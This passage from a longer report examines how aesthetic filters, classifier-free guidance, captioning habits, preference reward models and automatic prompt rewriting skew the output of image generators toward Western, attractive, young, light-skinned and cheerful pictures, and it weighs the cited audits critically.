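LAION's other influential filter ignores the caption. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor gives each picture a score meant to predict how much people would like it on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on that selection. A much smaller set, with about 625,000 images scoring 6.5 or more, is popular for fine-tuning. (Developers also use aesthetic predictors as reward models, which the next section takes up.)

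Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the predictor in three ways. They first used the captions in LAION's own selection to compare how often words appeared above the 6.5 cutoff with how often they would by chance. "Woman" or "women" ranked highest of all the identity terms. Captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common above the cutoff than expected by chance, while those that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians did better. Of the top images, 15,706 had "woman" or "women" in the caption, 102 had "gay", 9 had "transgender" and none had "non-binary".

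Captions are a rough guide to what is in a picture. "White" appeared in 9,617 of the top captions, but in the captions Hong and colleagues inspected from their own data, the word mostly described clothes. Words for Asian and African people did better than "European" or "Caucasian", perhaps because English captions rarely mention that someone is white.

Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. Because so few images reached 6.5, the table uses a minimum score of 6.

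| Museum department | Images | Median score | Images scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor has an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white, Western tastes. The table supports this less well than it first appears to. Greek and Roman art, the traditional foundation of the Western canon, has the lowest median score of any department. European sculpture and decorative arts score about the same as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Islamic art has a larger share of images scoring 6 or higher than European sculpture and decorative arts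 do. No images from the African, American and Oceanian department score that high, but this is weak evidence because only about two would have done so at the European sculpture department's rate.

These low-scoring departments all hold many three-dimensional objects. The predictor scores flat pictures higher than photographs of vases, armour and statues, as Taylor and colleagues suggest, and the museum's departments differ greatly in how many flat pictures they hold. A fairer test would compare similar works, such as Persian miniatures and European portraits. This confound matters less for the effect on training data. If a culture's art is mostly carving and metalwork, a filter that gives photographs of objects low scores removes that art, whatever the reason for the scores.

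The third test avoids the problem because it used 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western painters from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The predictor clearly gave realist paintings higher scores. It gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only 1 of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Taylor and colleagues also find a "male gaze" in the predictor, citing the captions about women. That reading fits poorly with the scores for nude paintings, since only 3 of 1,923 reached 6.5.

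### Who supplied the ratings

Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's history through code, old posts and an unlisted YouTube video to find out where this taste came from. Schuhmann built the predictor alone, from three sets of rated pictures.

About 60% of the pictures came from DPChallenge, an English-language website for photography contests, where members rated them between 2002 and 2012, about 210 times each. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures that 294 enthusiasts had rated, most of them only once. The 50 most active people supplied 87.4% of these ratings. The people who compiled this set warned that the raters were mostly Western and that their taste would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". The last 6% were pictures of logos, rated by 18 volunteers. Schuhmann chose the predictor's design and the weight of each set by looking at the results and picking the ones he liked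 best.

Unlike the other ratings, the contest ratings reflected how well DPChallenge members thought a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes. Photographs for themes like fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor was trained on average scores without the themes, so it may have learned to mark pictures down for being gloomy, which would be a second possible source of the cheerfulness. Averaging also hid disagreement, which was greatest over unconventional photographs.

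Schuhmann described the work as unfinished and asked for volunteers to improve it, so it would be unfair to call it a plan to impose his taste on the world. Other developers adopted it unfinished, and by January 2026 LAION had released no replacement.

### From frequencies to defaults

An image model that had learned to predict noise perfectly would generate each kind of picture for a caption about as often as that kind appeared with the caption in its training data. If 70% of the training pictures captioned "a teacher with students" showed a lecture, about 70% of the pictures the model generated from that caption would too.

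That would still leave 30% of the pictures showing something else. Most image models narrow the range further with a technique called guidance, which pushes each picture closer to the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual version. During training, the software sometimes hides the caption, so the same network also learns to predict noise without one. During sampling, it makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

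$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

With $w = 1$, this is just the ordinary prediction with the caption. Larger values move the picture away from what the model would draw without a prompt and towards whatever the prompt adds. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the idealised result. The chance of a picture $x$ for a caption $c$ becomes proportional to

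$$p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

where $p(x)$ is how common the picture is overall and $p(c \mid x)$ is how likely it is to have that caption.

Suppose that lecturing and listening pictures are equally common in the training data, but that a lecturing picture is three times as likely to have the caption "a teacher", perhaps because of the blackboard. With $w = 1$, the odds are 3 to 1, so 75% of the generated pictures show lecturing. With the same training data, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, at $w = 2$ and 27 to 1, or 96%, at $w = 3$.

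Guidance strengthens only the features that make a picture more likely to have the caption, and these are often close to a stereotype. If pictures of lecturing were three times as common as pictures of listening but no more likely to have the caption, their share would stay at 75% whatever the value of $w$.

Developers accept the loss of variety because individual pictures look better and fit the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans presented the method as a trade-off between quality and diversity. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), which proposes a way to restore variety, describes the rarer kinds of picture as systematically suppressed.

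Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, measured how sampling settings affect bias in small models whose training data they controlled. In one dataset, most faces labelled "young" were female and most labelled "old" were male. In another, most examples of each handwritten digit had a matching background colour. With the same model, a high guidance setting made these links stronger than they were in the data, and a low one could make them weaker.

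The test on a full-sized image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, varied the number of sampling steps rather than the guidance strength. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. A single measurement of a model's skew therefore describes the model at particular settings. Rahman and colleagues also warn that a correction that balances the pictures at one guidance strength may fail at another.

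### Prompts in other languages

Before an image model can use a prompt, a component called the text encoder turns the words into numbers. If developers trained the encoder mostly on English, it may capture little from a Finnish prompt except that the text is Finnish.

*SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) tested whether a prompt's language affects the picture more than the cultural identity it names. The prompts, such as "a photo of a German person", each named one of 171 identities. Native speakers translated them from English into 13 other languages, and seven image models generated pictures from them. For a picture of a German person prompted in Finnish, for example, the researchers measured its similarity to the average picture of Germans across all languages and to the average picture from Finnish prompts across all identities. They subtracted the second similarity from the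 first, so a negative score means that the language outweighed the identity.

Six of the seven models had negative average scores. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, but even there the language tended to have the stronger influence for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers hadn't included in its training. In the two models the researchers examined layer by layer, the effect grew stronger in the later layers of the text encoder. All models but one had a "strong" tendency of this kind in at least two languages, but the researchers defined "strong" as the lowest quarter of all model-language combinations, so some combinations had to qualify.

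Finnish prompts often produced people in snowy forests. With the model Kandinsky 3, over 30% of the pictures from prompts in Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and several other languages had descriptions with words such as "butterflies" or "dreamlike". With its predecessor, "blood" appeared in the descriptions of about a quarter of the pictures from Chinese prompts. One plausible explanation is that the few Finnish captions in the training data came with pictures of Finland, while the encoder's output for some other languages was little better than noise.

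Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, describe what looks like the opposite fault. They gave models prompts in local languages that named only an object or a scene, such as "a traditional building" in Turkish. The pictures often looked vaguely Western or didn't suggest any particular place. Vision models matched only 23% of AltDiffusion's pictures to the correct one of 15 language regions, compared with 44% when the prompt also named the culture.

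Shi and colleagues conclude that the models have the cultural knowledge but don't activate it. In a second experiment, which supports this conclusion, they found a few units inside another model, PEA-Diffusion, that responded to cultural words. Switching these off cut the success rate from 36% to 8%, while switching off random units barely changed it. But even when the prompt named the culture, more than half of the pictures were unrecognisable or looked as if they came from somewhere else, so the models probably also lack some of the knowledge.

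The two studies are compatible because their prompts differ. When a Finnish prompt asks for a German, the language shouldn't override the request. But a Turkish prompt for a building doesn't specify where the building is, and Shi and colleagues assume that it should look Turkish. Many users would agree, but a Turkish student who needs a picture of an ordinary office block might not.

These are mostly older models with downloadable weights. The prompt's language hardly changed the value scores of the newer generators that Lyu and colleagues tested. Strange butterflies are therefore probably a temporary problem for widely spoken languages, but Turkish users may keep getting an English speaker's default for longer.

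### Does the model add to the skew?

In 2023, two papers made bias in image models widely known. Federico Bianchi and colleagues argued in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that Stable Diffusion amplified stereotypes. In *Stable Bias*, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues found that image models roughly followed the demographics of American jobs but consistently underrepresented marginalised groups. Roos and colleagues point out that Bianchi's group compared the pictures with real-world statistics. This comparison can show whether the pictures distort the world, but not whether the model or its training data is responsible.

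Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion with its own training data for 62 occupations. They measured amplification as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures. In their example, 25% of the training pictures of engineers showed women, but only 10% of the generated ones did, so $A = 40 - 25 = 15$ points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points, which looks like a model making its data's bias much worse.

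Most of the gap came from the captions. People mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender for 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. A test prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" leaves gender out, so the fair comparison is with training pictures whose captions also leave it out. In those pictures, only about 10% of the engineers were women, as in the generated pictures. When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that had no gender words and resembled the prompts, average amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it was 0.68 points.

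The last figure understates amplification, because many of those captions specify the person's gender. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points. The wording of the prompt also mattered. After both corrections, 8.72 points remained unexplained for occupation prompts that began "A portrait photo of", compared with 1.11 for those that began "A photo of the face of". Guidance may account for part of the remainder, though nobody in this dispute has shown that for a full-sized model.

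Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced its training data, at least for gender and jobs. Someone who types "an engineer" can still get nine men out of ten from a model whose training pictures of engineers were one-quarter women. Developers might narrow that gap more by improving captions than by building a new image model.

The same habit of captioning may explain some of the Western defaults. An English-speaking photographer will probably caption a wedding in Ohio "wedding", but may well caption one in Jaipur "Indian wedding". A model trained on such captions would learn to associate "wedding" on its own with weddings like the one in Ohio, even if the data included many Indian weddings. This is an inference from the results on gender, and it would be easy to test on LAION's captions.

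Machine-written captions, like those the Lens team got from GPT-4.1, change the problem but don't remove it. A 109-word caption probably describes the clothes and the building in both weddings, but it is even less like the short prompts people type. Seshadri and colleagues recommend rewriting captions to resemble real prompts.

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compares about 16,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Flux-1 with 8,000 Google image search results for the same prompts. When a prompt described a place favourably, such as "a beautiful town", 99% of both models' pictures showed Western places. Google's results were about 62% Western, 30% Asian and 8% Middle Eastern. The newer model wasn't more varied. For low-income jobs, 88% of the people in Flux-1's pictures were white, compared with 43% in Stable Diffusion's.

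The web clearly has enough pictures of beautiful Asian towns to fill nearly a third of a page of search results, so what is online doesn't force a 99% Western default. But comparing search results with generated images can't show how much of the gap comes from filtering, captions or guidance, because a search engine ranks its results and those results aren't a model's training data.

### What companies no longer disclose

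Researchers could study early versions of Stable Diffusion this way because the training data was public. LAION withdrew the LAION-5B dataset in December 2023, after an outside researcher found that it included links to images of child sexual abuse. By then, artists and photo agencies had begun to sue over copyright. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such scrutiny made developers more secretive. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, Stability AI said only that it used "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". OpenAI describes its training data about as briefly.

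We therefore don't know whether the leading commercial generators ever used LAION's predictor or a CLIP filter. Some documented models, including *Nucleus-Image* and *Lens*, still use such filters. But the pass rates in the DataComp audit are for one filter on one pool, and the pass rates for another company's filter could be better or worse. To calculate those rates, an auditor needs the pictures the company threw away as well as those it kept.

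## How preference tuning passes on the raters' taste

An image model trained on captioned pictures can draw many versions of any scene, including some with smears or six-fingered hands. Preference tuning shifts the model towards the versions people like. People like sharp pictures and correct hands, but they also like good-looking faces, and a single score combines these preferences.

Preference tuning is common. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) checked the documentation of all 18 image models with downloadable weights that LMArena ranked in August 2026. LMArena is a website where visitors choose between pictures from two models. Ten of the 18 had gone through some preference tuning, three hadn't, and the documentation was unclear for the other five. Of the downloadable models whose values Lyu and colleagues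 measured, HiDream-O1 is among the ten, and FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4 are among the unclear cases.

### From votes to a habit

Raters look at two or more pictures for the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each picture a score, $r$, and the usual fitting rule (the Bradley–Terry model) assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people pick the first picture:

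$$P(\text{picture 1 wins}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores mean an even split. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the splits it predicts match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Tuning changes the image model so that its pictures score higher. If the score were all that mattered, the model could end up drawing the same high-scoring picture every time, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, the new chance of drawing a picture $x$ is

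$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the score dominates.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a picture of a teacher listening over one of a teacher lecturing, and that the untuned model draws the two equally often. The score gap that predicts the raters' split is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With $\beta = 0.1$, tuning multiplies the odds of listening by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58, so about 98% of the new pictures show a teacher listening. With $\beta = 1$, the pictures would split 60–40, as the raters did. Tuning can also reverse a leaning from the training data. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that began with 90% lecturing would end up with roughly 86% listening.

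This case is idealised, because real tuning usually stops short of the best trade-off and reward models only estimate what raters would choose. But it shows how a mild difference of opinion among raters can lead to pictures that nearly all reflect the same preference.

The votes also leave out how strongly people feel. A 60–40 split could mean that everyone slightly prefers the listening teacher but would be happy with either picture, or that 60% of people firmly want one picture and 40% firmly want the other. The reward model learns the same score gap in both cases, but in the second, the 40% would get the picture they want about one time in sixty.

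### Who voted, and on what question

Alibaba's Qwen Team built its own reward models, and other companies may do the same, so outside researchers mostly audit public ones, such as the widely used PickScore, ImageReward and Human Preference Score (HPS) series. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of these models gathered raters' votes, and Mannering and colleagues quote the instructions given to raters.

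| Reward model | Dataset and raters | Prompts | What raters had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic: anonymous visitors to a web app, choosing between pictures | The visitors' own | "Click the image you personally prefer." |
| HPSv2 | HPDv2: annotators, ranking pictures from ten image models | Real users' prompts, edited by a language model | Personal aesthetic appeal, fit to the prompt, image quality |
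| ImageReward | ImageRewardDB: annotators, marking each picture and then ranking them | Real users' prompts | Fit to the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness |

Pick-a-Pic's voters were anonymous, and Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the other raters only as human annotators, so it is hard to say whose taste these scores reflect, or even which countries the raters came from.

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of the raters for HPSv3, a later model in the HPS series, were between 18 and 40. Raters had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. These checks remove careless ratings, but they also remove pairs on which careful people disagree. They would probably exclude a pair that split raters 60–40, like the two teachers. The reward model would still score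 both pictures, but it would have to extrapolate from pairs that people agreed on.

### Good looks count as quality

Mannering and colleagues tested whether the attractiveness of a face affects how people rank pictures. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four supposedly AI-generated faces, although two in each set were photographs of celebrities. Some people ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone also rated how attractive each face was.

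The researchers then compared the two real photographs in each set, where AI faults couldn't explain the ranking. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instruction asked about quality. The tendency was stronger when the instruction mentioned aesthetic preference, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3 times in 100. However, people rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive.

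This could affect public leaderboards, many of which use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by wins and losses. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated tournaments using their raters' choices. When they matched less attractive real faces against more attractive AI faces, the AI faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller (10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 34). The researchers chose these match-ups to show a weakness, so the result doesn't measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is.

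Reward models that learn from such votes seem to pick up the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues took 100 faces and used software to strengthen or weaken one of 40 features at a time, such as a pointy nose or blond hair, producing 16,000 edited pictures. One of the features was "attractive", a label that people had given to faces in the original dataset. Its correlation with the model's score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, another preference model. No other feature correlated more strongly with any of these four scores. "Attractive" wasn't among the top five features for CLIP or the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which learned from other kinds of data.

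Editing a face to be more attractive may also change its age, make-up or image quality. In unedited photographs, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score was 0.35, so attractiveness explained about an eighth of the variation in scores. This effect is weaker than the one found with edited faces, but the editing software can't have caused it.

ImageReward had the lowest correlation with attractiveness (0.30), and that correlation disappeared when each picture came with a detailed caption. The instructions to its raters also put the least weight on personal taste. This fits the experiment on wording, although ImageReward also differs from the other models in design.

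### An unattractive face, on request

Mannering et al. and Abdel Magid et al. both used a method called ReNO to see how a reward model changes pictures. ReNO adjusts the starting noise and leaves the image model unchanged. The software generates a picture, scores it, works out which small change to the noise would raise the score, and repeats. This shows the direction in which a reward model pushes pictures, but not how far an actual tuning run would push them.

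Mannering and colleagues gave three image models the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 as the reward model. A separate program rated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. PixArt-α's faces began at 0.15, in line with the prompt, but averaged 0.87 after 20 steps. SDXL-Turbo's rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure fit to the prompt as well as beauty, yet its score rose as the pictures stopped matching the prompt.

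The researchers also tuned two models by changing the networks themselves, using HPSv2.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore for a small model that draws only faces. In both, predicted attractiveness rose during tuning, and the faces became noticeably younger and more often female. In the PickScore run, non-white faces often turned white.

Such faces also appear without preference tuning. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 pictures from prompts about appearance, such as "a man with a big nose". They showed 1,200 of these to 60 women and non-binary people in the UK who used social media. The raters judged that 86.5% of the people pictured had lighter skin and 74% were young. About 22% of the pictures contained explicit content, which was more common when the prompt named a supposedly ugly trait. Mannering and colleagues list one of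 the two image models used, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, as having had no preference tuning, so the light skin and youth in its pictures must come from something earlier, such as the training data.

Raters found no clear overall difference in how well pictures matched flattering and unflattering prompts, although Dinkar and colleagues had expected the models to tend not to draw unattractive features. PixArt-α could also draw unattractive faces until ReNO changed the noise. These results suggest that image models can learn to draw unattractive faces and that preference scores then steer them away from it. A direct test would give the same unflattering prompts to one model before and after tuning.

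Mannering and colleagues tried to remove the effect by adjusting the scores. Their software estimates how attractive a face is, then subtracts an amount chosen to make the score as independent of attractiveness as possible while changing it little. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. The software learned its idea of beauty from particular people, so any bias in their ideas carries over. The method also corrects only for qualities that somebody has thought to measure. A developer would need a separate correction for youth, cheerfulness or teachers who listen, and would first have to decide that raters were wrong to favor that quality.

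The researchers think that asking raters better questions would be a more lasting remedy. They suggest asking about fidelity instead of taste, having raters score several qualities separately, and testing whether giving raters more time per picture helps.

### Clothes, gender and race

Abdel Magid and colleagues applied ReNO to ordinary prompts, such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". They used three image models and several reward models, then had a classifier judge whether each picture was safe for work. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of pictures flagged as unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, the person loses their clothes during the optimisation, although the prompt never mentions clothing.

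The classifier had four levels, and the researchers counted everything above the lowest as unsafe, so many of the flagged pictures may be only mildly suggestive. The low threshold doesn't explain the difference between women and men, but the origin of PickScore's votes might. An earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, which suggests that some of the app's anonymous users were asking for sexual pictures.

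To test for race, the researchers used prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They first searched for starting noise that would make a model draw, for example, a Black woman, then ran ReNO and checked who the final picture showed. With ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the pictures that started with a Black person ended with someone the software classified as White. For all non-White groups together, the figure was 76% with ImageReward, 89% with HPS and 36% with CLIP. Pictures that started with a White person almost always ended with one. With ImageReward, 39% of the pictures that started with a woman ended with a man.

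There are two reasons to doubt the size of these figures. First, the software assigned race by using CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of people who had stated their own race, and HPS is itself a modified version of CLIP. Second, the researchers had to search for the unusual starting noise, so almost any change might have sent the picture back to the model's usual White doctor. A further test partly answers the second doubt. When the researchers ran ReNO in reverse, to lower the score, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, so the drift depends on the direction of the change.

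The same study scored matched sets of pictures in which the people differed mainly in race or gender. The reward models HPS and ImageReward gave White people the highest scores and Asian people the lowest on average, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". Scores for men and women followed the US job market, except that men also scored higher in a number of jobs that mostly women do. Women didn't score higher in any of the jobs that mostly men do.

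In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender preferences from raters' votes to generated videos. They began with pairs of pictures, one showing a man and the other a woman doing the same activity. In HPDv2, raters chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, raters chose the woman more often for 11 of 18, which is close to chance.

Next, the researchers compared reward models' scores for pictures of men and women. Finally, they used each reward model to tune the same video model, then gave the tuned model prompts that named an ethnic group but not a gender, such as "an East Asian person is baking cookies". The table shows score gaps in standard deviations, and a positive gap means higher scores for pictures of men. The percentages are calculated from the published gender scores.

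| Reward model used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

Preference tuning can therefore increase or reduce a skew, depending on the reward model, and two versions of the same scorer had opposite effects. The votes behind HPSv2.1 aren't public, so outsiders can't check why. A small gap in scores also came with a large change in the videos, as with the two teachers. Cai and colleagues later exploited this by deliberately building reward models that favoured one gender.

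The reward model's leaning doesn't determine the outcome by itself, though. The researchers also tested T2V-Turbo, a video model that its developers had tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other scorers. In that model, the share of men rose from 88% to 92%.

The results for race are harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues say that tuning with HPSv2.1 improved the balance for White people, because the group's over-representation score fell. This score compares each group's share with an equal split, but the published numbers add up only if the split covers just the groups that appeared in the videos, which were four before tuning and two afterwards. If so, the White share was about 89% before tuning, and about 87% after tuning with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. Black and East Asian people, who had each made up only one or two per cent, disappeared from the videos made after tuning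 with either version of HPS.

The two audits also disagree about whether HPS favours White people. Abdel Magid and colleagues found strong evidence that it does, but in Cai and colleagues' test, HPSv2.0 gave White people slightly lower scores than other groups. Cai and colleagues used full scenes of people baking or fishing, while some of Abdel Magid and colleagues' pictures were plain portraits, so surroundings may affect the scores as much as faces do.

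### Altered skin or altered pictures?

Xu's audit, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (August 2026), questions whether some of these scores respond to skin colour at all. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces in small steps, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. If a scorer favoured light skin, its score should rise steadily as the skin gets lighter. Instead, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and PickScore scored the original photograph highest or nearly highest, and changes in either direction lowered the score.

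Xu then made the same change to everything except the skin, and the scores from these two models fell by about as much as before. The models seem to penalise tampering with any part of a picture, which Xu calls a fidelity preference.

This pattern doesn't hold for every scorer or every kind of image alteration. HPSv2's scores barely changed with skin lightness, and ImageReward's changed too little to be sure of an effect. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures.

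The same experiment gave different results on 54 AI-generated pictures, where the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor clearly favoured darker skin. Choosing the best-scoring of four versions darkened the skin by about one step on the six-step scale that dermatologists use, but had no measurable effect on real faces. HPSv2 favoured darker skin on generated faces and lighter skin on real ones. Testing only generated faces would therefore have shown a preference that doesn't carry over to photographs.

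Xu states that these results neither confirm nor refute Abdel Magid and colleagues' findings on race. A person's apparent race also depends on hair and face shape, which Xu left unchanged. The scorers also differ, since the drift towards White faces came from HPS, ImageReward and CLIP, while Xu's effect is clear only for PickScore and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. If HPS does favour White faces, its weak response to skin lightness suggests that other features are responsible. Xu's audit does not affect the findings on sexualised pictures and attractive faces. It does count against claims based only on generated pictures about how scorers treat real people's skin tone.

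When developers filter photographs for a training set, the results on real faces are the relevant ones. During preference tuning, the reward model scores the generator's own pictures, so a preference that exists only for generated faces can still change what the generator draws.

### One standard of beauty

Guo and colleagues argue that tuning the light, colour and mood of generated pictures, as well as the faces, towards one average taste narrows what people can make. Artists often want a picture to be harsh, murky or sad. The Dada movement, for example, used deliberate ugliness to respond to the First World War.

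To test this, they took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to include usually unwanted qualities, such as bad lighting or clashing colours. Image models generated pictures from both versions, and each reward model picked the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt. CLIP, which has had no preference training, agreed with a separate AI judge in 91% of cases. HPSv2.1 agreed in 57% and HPSv3 in 38%, which is worse than guessing. Since HPSv2.1 is a modified version of CLIP, its failure probably comes from the preference training rather than an inability to understand the prompt.

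Some image models had the same problem. DanceFlux is a version of the image model Flux Dev tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. About 64% of the time, its picture for the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its picture for the original caption did. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned with PickScore followed the rewritten prompts about as often as the untuned model, so tuning for beauty doesn't always stop a model from drawing something ugly on request.

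The researchers also tested moods, using pairs of pictures that differed only in the person's expression. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one in 19% of cases. It did somewhat better on fear (32%) and sadness (44%). DanceFlux drew happy faces well but often drew neutral or cheerful ones when prompted for anger or sadness. Preference tuning is therefore another possible source of the smiles at generated dinner tables, besides stock photographs and photo contests.

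Real art also scores poorly on this scale. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Tuning a generator with HPSv3 will therefore move it away from pictures like these paintings.

Guo and colleagues call the effect on people "reversed alignment". Developers align a model with an average taste, and the model then aligns its users with that taste. Somebody who asks for a bleak picture and keeps getting a pretty one may give up, or start to think that a good picture should be pretty. The effect is plausible, but their experiments tested only models, so they don't show that anyone's taste has changed.

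One argument for this tuning is that most users want attractive pictures. Someone making a birthday card has no use for murky lighting, and a company has good reason to make attractive pictures the default. Many of the qualities in the rewritten prompts also look like faults. Guo and colleagues answer that nearly all of them are legitimate choices of style, and that even blur can convey movement or feeling. They add that a majority's taste shouldn't override a particular user's request.

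Both sides can be right because they are mostly talking about different prompts. The majority's taste is a good reason to make faces attractive by default when the prompt leaves the matter open, and Guo and colleagues themselves accept that a system may follow general preferences by default. But that taste doesn't justify ignoring a prompt that asks for an unattractive face.

Even for open prompts, users' preferences justify less skew than tuning can produce. If 60% of users want a glamorous plumber, that supports drawing one often, but not 98% of the time. The votes may not even show that users want glamour, since looks influenced people who were supposed to rank faces for fidelity, a measure of picture quality.

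An image generator may be able to please most users and still follow the prompts of those who want something different. In the same tests, Google's Nano Banana followed the rewritten prompts far more closely than the Flux and Stable Diffusion models did, and it made conventionally attractive pictures when the prompt didn't ask for anything else.

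## How automatic prompt rewriting adds cultural stereotypes

Filtering and preference tuning change the image model before anyone uses it. Prompt rewriting happens later, each time somebody asks for a picture.

Companies rewrite prompts mainly because short prompts make poor pictures. Image models often learn from long captions, like the 109-word ones the Lens team used, while people type prompts as short as "a living room". Google's developer guide *Use prompt rewriter* says that the extra detail improves the pictures, and that without it they may also match the prompt less well. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which describes the rewriter built into OpenAI's DALL·E 3, gives diversity and safety as further reasons. The safety guidance is meant to steer requests away from public figures, copyrighted characters, and sexual or violent content.

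### What goes in and what comes out

The language model receives the user's prompt and standing instructions from the company, and returns a longer prompt. In Microsoft's example, the six words "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" become more than 80. The longer version adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. A painting of the container port on a grey afternoon would have matched the original prompt just as well.

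OpenAI still describes automatic rewriting in its current documentation and gives the purpose as "improved performance". In its example, the original prompt describes a cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewrite makes clear that the otter is wearing the scarf, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" in a "warm, heartwarming style". The original prompt didn't specify that style, so rewriting may be one more source of the cheerfulness in generated pictures.

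Most users never see the rewritten prompt. According to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026), companies return it through the interfaces that programmers use, but not on their websites. Even programmers don't always get it. Google returned it only when the original prompt had fewer than 30 words, and xAI began returning an empty field around March 2026. Google let developers turn its rewriter off, but Microsoft's customers couldn't do so for DALL·E 3.

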